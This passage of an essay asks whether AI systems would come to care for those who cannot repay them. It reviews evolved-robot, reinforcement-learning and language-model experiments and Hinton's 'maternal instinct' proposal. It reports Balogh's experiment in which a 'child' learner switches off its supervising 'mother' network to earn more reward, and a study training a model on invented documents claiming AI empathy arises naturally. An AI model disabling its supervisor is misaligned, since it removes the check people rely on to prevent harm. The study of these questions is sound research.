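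Need is a good candidate for a concept of this kind. A hungry baby, a thirsty dog and a man with a pressure sore look very different, but each will get worse unless a particular thing happens, and improve if it does. A learner that grasps this can predict when the baby will stop crying, what the dog will walk towards and why the sister gets up at night. A system that learned to predict human behaviour well would probably find the concept, whether or not its designers had thought of it.

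Learning to predict the effects of someone's need would not by itself make an artificial learner want to relieve it. Three learners could represent need in exactly the same way and predict its effects equally well, but one might value an outcome more when it relieves someone's need, another might be indifferent, and the third might value it less. All three would score the same on prediction, so training on prediction alone would not favor any of them. In *Sympathetic Minds*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants only to make paperclips and regards people as machines with levers, which it must understand well enough to get the result it wants.

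As Millidge suggests, a learner could come to value meeting other people's needs because it values meeting its own, but only if it has needs that affect its reward. A language model that has read many descriptions of toothache has an excellent concept of it. But unless its training ties reward or punishment to a similar state of its own, it has no dislike of toothache that could extend to other people's.

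A shared concept does make care easier to build on purpose. Natural selection could not encode the concept of need in the genome, so parental care evolved to respond to cues such as a cry or a round face. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that gradient descent, the method of small corrections that developers use to train neural networks, is far better than evolution at instilling complex concepts. Designers might therefore be able to reward attention to need itself. A machine trained this way could be as attentive to the bearded brother as to a baby, and would have no reason to prefer puppies to rats.

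But the same precision could make care narrower. Human concern reaches strangers and animals partly because the mechanisms behind it are imprecise. If designers accurately rewarded a system for meeting the needs of paying customers, its concern might not extend to anyone else.

### Care learned from human writing

Many AI systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including parenting advice, nursing manuals, novels, and letters from people grieving for their dogs. A model trained on this writing may comfort a frightened stranger much as a kind person would. This would not by itself show that intelligence leads to kindness in a machine with no mammalian ancestors, because the model may have learned the behavior from what people wrote.

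The conclusion does not follow, because the model learned its caring behaviour from people, who are mammals. Its kindness therefore adds little to the evidence that people themselves provide, just as a second copy of a chronicle adds little to the evidence about a battle. The model shows that a machine can acquire caring behaviour from examples, but not that a machine would develop it without them.

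If a model learned to care from human writing, its care might show human biases. People write more tenderly about puppies than about rats, and more tenderly about babies than about disabled men of forty. A model with no innate response to round faces might still favour a puppy over a rat in equal pain, and human writing would be the most likely explanation. The absence of such a bias would be weaker evidence against this origin, since developers might have trained the bias away.

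Better evidence of convergence would come from a learner that had never encountered human writing or behaviour. Its designers would put it in a world with creatures that sometimes needed help and could never return it, and would give it no reward for helping. It would be striking if the learner kept helping even when this left it worse off, long after it could have learned that it gained nothing by helping. Byrnes's argument implies that any early helpfulness would fade, much as the estimate did in the hug example.

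None of this makes inherited care less useful. Human children also learn much of their kindness from others, and people benefit from good care wherever the carer learned it. If a machine reliably detected the brother's discomfort and turned him gently, his sister could sleep through the night.

For someone who cannot repay a machine's help, it matters whether the machine would keep helping. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model can predict and imitate friendly people without being friendly, just as it can predict what a drunk will say without getting drunk. A good enough imitation would serve that person well in situations like those people have written about, but might fail in unfamiliar ones. Soares also worries about systems that examine and revise their own aims. He imagines an AI that notices it is kind only to people in front of its camera. It could resolve the inconsistency by becoming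 kind to everyone or by ceasing to be kind at all.

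## What artificial systems show so far

Simulated robots have evolved to share food, a learning program has avoided hurting a simulated cat, and language models have written with concern about farm animals. Such behaviour is evidence of convergence only if nobody built it in and the system had no human examples to copy. Otherwise it shows that people can make a system that behaves this way.

### Robots that evolved to share

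Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, simulated small wheeled robots that searched an arena for food and pushed it to a white wall. Each group had eight robots and eight food items. A robot that delivered an item could keep a reward of c, or give it up so that the other seven robots shared a reward of b equally. A neural network controlled each robot, and 33 genes set the strengths of the network's 33 connections.

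The genes started as random numbers, and over 500 generations, robots that collected more reward passed on more copies of their genes. The researchers set relatedness (r) by putting clones in the same group, and combined five levels of relatedness with five values of c/b. In every case, sharing became common when r was greater than c/b, which is Hamilton's rule rearranged. When r equalled c/b, selection neither favoured nor opposed sharing, and the level of sharing drifted.

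Among unrelated robots, sharing stayed close to zero, even when giving up an item brought the rest of the group 100 times what the giver lost. The robots could not remember past encounters, so none could return a favour. This result counts against convergence, because sharing did not evolve among unrelated robots that could not repay it, even though it was very useful to the group.

But the robots helped non-kin when kin were nearby. To get a relatedness of about 0.25, the researchers made each group from three sets of clones: two sets of three robots and one set of two. A robot from a set of three had two clones among its seven companions, so five-sevenths of what it shared went to unrelated robots. When c/b was very low, these robots still shared nearly everything. They could not direct food to their clones, so selection could act only on the average effect of sharing, as it does with gulls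 that feed any chick in the nest. Help for non-kin therefore evolved as a by-product of help for kin, even though the robots had no mammalian ancestors.

Other experiments with evolved robots fit this pattern. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes one in which related robots worked together to push large tokens, to their own disadvantage, while unrelated robots went for small tokens they could push alone. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots without memory foraged in pairs, either with a clone or with a random partner. Those with clones evolved to help often. Those with random partners helped less than they did by accident when the researchers made the partner invisible. They seem to have avoided their partners because collisions were harmful.

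Parental care, as distinct from sharing food with companions, can also evolve in simulations. In the grid world of Taylor-Davies and colleagues, agents could see whether a neighbour was an infant and, separately, whether it was their own offspring. They could therefore have evolved a rule of feeding any infant, much like a response to the baby schema. Yet in runs where agents fed one another more, they also aimed the food more selectively at their own young (r² = 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The researchers do not report how much food went to other agents' infants. The simulation is evidence that parental care is convergent, since the behaviour evolved from random networks with no instruction to care, but it does not show whether concern for other parents' young is convergent too.

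A simulation with language models seems more encouraging. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) gave agents selfish, kin-focused, reciprocal or universal moral types and had them find food, raise offspring and interact. Some kin-focused parents gave nearly all their health points to their young. The universal and reciprocal agents survived most reliably. The selfish agents did badly in every setting and sometimes killed one another pre-emptively when food was scarce.

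But the researchers had chosen the types, and the language models had already learned from human writing how a selfish or generous character behaves. The generous agents also did well largely because they helped one another. The simulation therefore provides evidence about the benefits of cooperation, but very little about whether care for those who cannot repay it would arise by itself.

Selection might also act on AI systems outside the laboratory, because people copy some systems and abandon others. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models this process mathematically, treating alignment as a service to humans that leaves an AI lineage with fewer copies. If people reward aligned and self-directed systems equally, selection never favours alignment, because the service reduces only the aligned systems' copies while their competitors share the benefit. Alignment can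 spread if people direct their rewards to aligned systems. It can survive even when it is a disadvantage in normal times, if people restore aligned systems after a disaster that hits every copy in a lineage at once.

This is a form of reciprocity, and the disabled brother from earlier sections has no reward to give. Machines selected this way would look after him only if someone else, such as his sister, rewarded them for it, or if they served everyone because they could not tell who was able to reward them.

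### What the reward leaves out

A program can also learn from reward within its own lifetime. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) studied a tiny simulated world where two people, Anna and Béla, sometimes ask for water. The learner can serve them or do a task of its own that earns reward. Failing to serve a request within two steps counts as harm, as does giving anyone poisoned water.

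Balogh's first theorem concerns a learner that maximises only its own reward. Imagine two copies of this world that differ only in what counts as harm. Going thirsty is bad for Anna in one and good for her in the other. If this difference changes neither the learner's reward nor what it observes, the learners in the two worlds start the same and receive the same corrections, so they end up behaving identically.

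The proof takes one line. Balogh also checked it on a computer by reversing every harm label, and the learner's behaviour did not change. In a later test, a learner with nothing to mark harm missed requests at a rate of about 0.35 per step. It could detect that people were thirsty, but nothing in its training made thirst matter, so it almost never gave anyone water, which is the only reason it poisoned almost nobody.

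The theorem is compatible with Millidge's idea that value might spread from a learner's own experiences to other people's, but it implies that such concern would be the same whether or not it did any good. A learner that enjoyed warmth might come to value wrapping others in blankets, and would then wrap a man with a fever just as readily. To care about what happens to him, the learner needs what Balogh calls a witness, a source of information that depends on how he fares. Byrnes similarly argues that lasting concern needs a continuing source of reward.

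The theorem is relevant to convergence, but it covers very few real systems. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, which depend on whether an answer helped, and partly on human writing, which is full of information about what hurts people. Balogh says the theorem does not rule out that richer training could produce care, or that a language model's knowledge of care has some effect. The theorem is more relevant to people whose welfare hardly affects the training. The sister can give a poor rating to a machine that handles her brother roughly, but neither he nor a dog can.

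Gratitude is one possible reason for an artificial learner to help others, but a selfish one. In the water world, a learner that serves someone receives a token of thanks worth 3. Once its own task is worth more than 3, it does better by leaving the person thirsty. A penalty of 100 for harm only raises this threshold to 103. A learner that helps only for thanks also has no reason to help someone who cannot thank it.

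*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes a simulated robot that shared a room with a cat that could not repay it. The robot earned 1 point for every step it kept working, and the cat wandered at random. When the two collided, their positions decided which one got hurt. The robot stopped earning points if it was injured. Robots that learned in the standard way often hurt the cat, which then left the room, removing the only danger to them.

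The researchers then made the robot imagine changing places with the cat and estimate how good that position would be for a robot. They combined the two estimates with a selfishness setting, β, between 0 and 1:

combined value = β × value to the robot + (1 − β) × value in the cat's place

Suppose, for illustration, that hurting the cat would raise the value to the robot from 40 to 50 but lower the value in the cat's place from 40 to 0. Hurting it then has a combined value of 50β, and sparing it has a value of 40, so the robot hurts the cat only if β is above 0.8. In the experiment, less selfish robots hurt the cat less often. They learned more slowly but eventually found ways to survive without harming it.

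The standard robot's behaviour is weak evidence against convergence. It had learned that collisions were dangerous to itself but still hurt the cat. However, its input was a five-by-five grid of the room in which the robot was a 1 and the cat a −1, so it had little reason to develop a concept of injury that applied to both. The empathic robot shows only that the approach is feasible. Its designers wrote the procedure for changing places, and the program had access to the cat's position even when the robot could not see it.

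### Compassion learned from text

Language models have a far richer concept of injury than that robot, but they learned it from people and may have learned people's biases too. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) cites work by Jotautaitė and colleagues (2025) suggesting that language models may favour some species over others even more than humans do when the choice is implicit.

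Brazilek and Tidmarsh tried to make a model more compassionate by training it on texts about animal welfare. To measure the effect, they wrote 26 questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife and imaginary species. Another AI model judged the answers against up to 13 criteria. One criterion is whether the answer avoids giving some animals less care because of their species, appearance or familiarity, the kind of bias that Lorenz's account predicts in people.

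The model tested was Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. Its basic version, before any further training, scored 10.2 per cent. General training in following instructions, which was not about animals, raised this to between 17 and 20 per cent. The basic version may therefore have scored badly partly because it was poor at answering questions, rather than because it had learned nothing about compassion.

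For the main comparison, Brazilek and Tidmarsh started with a version of the model that could already follow instructions. They trained one copy on thousands of invented reports and policy papers that linked AI with concern for animals, and another on questions about animals with compassionate answers. The invented documents presented attention to animal welfare as something competent institutions do, and claimed that an AI trained to be a good assistant comes to empathise with other species of its own accord, but they never said that the model ought to care. Both copies then received ordinary training on unrelated subjects, to test whether the effect would last.

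| Later training on unrelated subjects | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents had a much larger effect at first, but their lead had almost disappeared after 5,000 further examples. The comparison was also uneven, because the copy trained on documents received about 27 times as much text about compassion. The other copy's score rose by 11 points during training unrelated to animals, which again suggests that the test partly measures skill at answering questions.

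The grading is another reason for caution, because the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wrote the documents and judged the answers. It may have given higher marks to answers that resembled its own writing. When the researchers had three different models write documents from the same templates, the copy trained on Gemini's documents scored 46.7 per cent, and the other two scored 37.3 and 38.4 per cent. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Gemini wrote better training material. Gemini could also have produced this pattern by giving higher marks to its own style, and the researchers had not yet compared its marks with those of human experts.

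The training also made the model more compassionate towards people, whom the documents never mentioned. Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared it with a model trained on documents about urban density. The animal-trained model scored higher on a separate test of compassion towards humans, and kept this advantage after further training on other subjects. Concern for one kind of creature can therefore spread to another in a language model. But the model had already been trained on a great deal of human writing, in which people who are kind to animals are often kind to people too, so it may have learned the connection there.

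How long the effects of such training last may depend on when the training happens. Brazilek and Tidmarsh contrast their result with that of Tice and colleagues (2025), who trained a model on documents describing AI systems as well behaved and found that the effect survived later training. Tice's team started with a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions.

These results all concern feasibility. The documents stated that empathy develops naturally in AI, but a model becoming more compassionate after reading them is not evidence that it does. The tests also measure written answers, which require no sacrifice from the model. They do not show whether it would keep looking after a hen when that interfered with another goal.

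### Hinton's proposal

Since August 2025, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has argued that developers should give AI "maternal instincts". Egan reports in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that people will not be able to keep much cleverer machines submissive. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He admitted that he did not know how to build such an instinct.

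He has since repeated the idea, telling Rogelberg (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies aren't concerned with the AI endgame*, that "they will be the mothers, and we will be the babies". *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that the main concern of present systems is to achieve whatever goal people give them, not human well-being. He does not expect such care to appear by itself, so his proposal is about whether it is feasible.

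A machine that can rewrite its own code might remove its maternal instinct. In an interview with Zhao (2025), Hinton argued that it would not want to, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their love for a child, even if it made their lives easier, because the child would suffer. By October 2026 he seemed less sure. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports that he questioned whether the drive to protect people could last in systems that can change their own code.

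His argument works for a machine that already cares about people more than anything else, but less well for one that has other, stronger aims. Balogh tested a related case, in which one network, the "mother", supervises another, the "child", and stops it when it is about to do harm. The child can switch the mother off. With the settings Balogh used, the child does better to do this whenever the thanks for helping is worth less than about 0.82 times the reward from its own task. When the task's reward was 6 and the thanks were worth 3, the child frequently switched the mother off in all five runs.

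In Balogh's solution, the child learns from the mother which actions are acceptable. The program then vetoes every unacceptable action, however much reward it would bring, as long as an acceptable one is available. Children with the veto caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. But Balogh had to define harm and prevent later learning from changing the veto. The method has worked only in very small worlds, and it does not give the child a preference for keeping the veto.

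Balogh's experiments also show how care can become tied to particular people. An early version of the child learned the names Anna and Béla, then failed a newcomer, Cili, in a quarter to a third of cases. A later version ignored names and represented only what mattered for helping, such as who had asked and how much time was left. After training with two people, it made no unsafe choices in worlds with up to 128 people. So a machine can respond to need without the attachment to individuals that seems to sustain much human care.

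### Objections to a maternal machine

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. Marie Boran cites his criticism with approval in her TechCentral.ie column, *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (2026), and adds that people turn to the mother metaphor because they have no satisfying engineering answer to the problem of control. Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?*, a reply to Thagard, agrees that a maternal AI is implausible but argues that missing biochemistry is not the only problem, because a machine that simulates emotion does so strategically.

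Thagard's objection is strong if a maternal instinct has to include a mother's feelings, but weaker if the aim is reliable care. Prairie voles without working oxytocin receptors still look after their pups, though they keep the rest of their biology. The evolved robots had only 33 connections and no hormones, yet they shared food. People would benefit from a machine's dependable help whether or not the machine felt anything.

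Edge's *Caring Machines* traces human caring to the ancient neural architecture of parental care, and argues that an entity unable to want or fear anything would remain impassive. The second claim is doubtful as a claim about behaviour, because the robots and the water-world learner chose between actions and pursued rewards, although nobody has suggested that they had experiences.

Another worry is that maternal machines would treat adults like infants. Egan reports that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a friend of Hinton's, rejected his framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. A commenter on the LessWrong post *should we align ai with maternal instinct* objects that even a successful version would mean "quite literal infantilisation" for the rest of human history. The post's author, a mother of two, adds that maternal instinct often fades as children grow up and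 can turn into control if it persists.

In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) discusses the writer Brian Christian's concern that powerful AI might spoil people and make them passive. Rousse replies that good caregivers try to develop the other person's ability to act and to care about things. A good mother, for example, does not keep tying her son's shoelaces into adulthood. On this view, the danger comes from AI that copies only the kind of mothering that suits a newborn.

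The objection is weaker for the brother, who does need someone to feed him and turn him in bed. But his sister notices what he likes and dislikes, and a machine that treated him exactly like a baby might not. The entrepreneur Emmett Shear, whom Egan also quotes, would prefer collaborative relationships between people and AI. Collaboration suits adults who have something to contribute, but it offers much less to someone who does not.

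Another commenter on LessWrong suggests that housecats have already done what Hinton proposes, by using human parental instincts to get care from a far more intelligent species. The comparison is closer than it looks, but also less comforting, because a parental response does not guarantee good treatment. People dote on cats and dogs in some societies and beat or abandon them in others.

Human mothers also nearly always love their own children more than other people's, so a machine with their instincts would need some way to decide whom to treat as its children. If it chose its owner's family, it might neglect everyone else. It might also become hostile to people it saw as a threat to the family, since thoughts of caring for a child can make people more prejudiced against outsiders. Schaller thinks the protective and nurturing sides of parental care may be separate systems. If they are, designers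 could try to copy only the nurturing side. Balogh's child, which learned to serve whoever asked, suggests that designers need not copy a mother's favouritism either, at least in a very small world.
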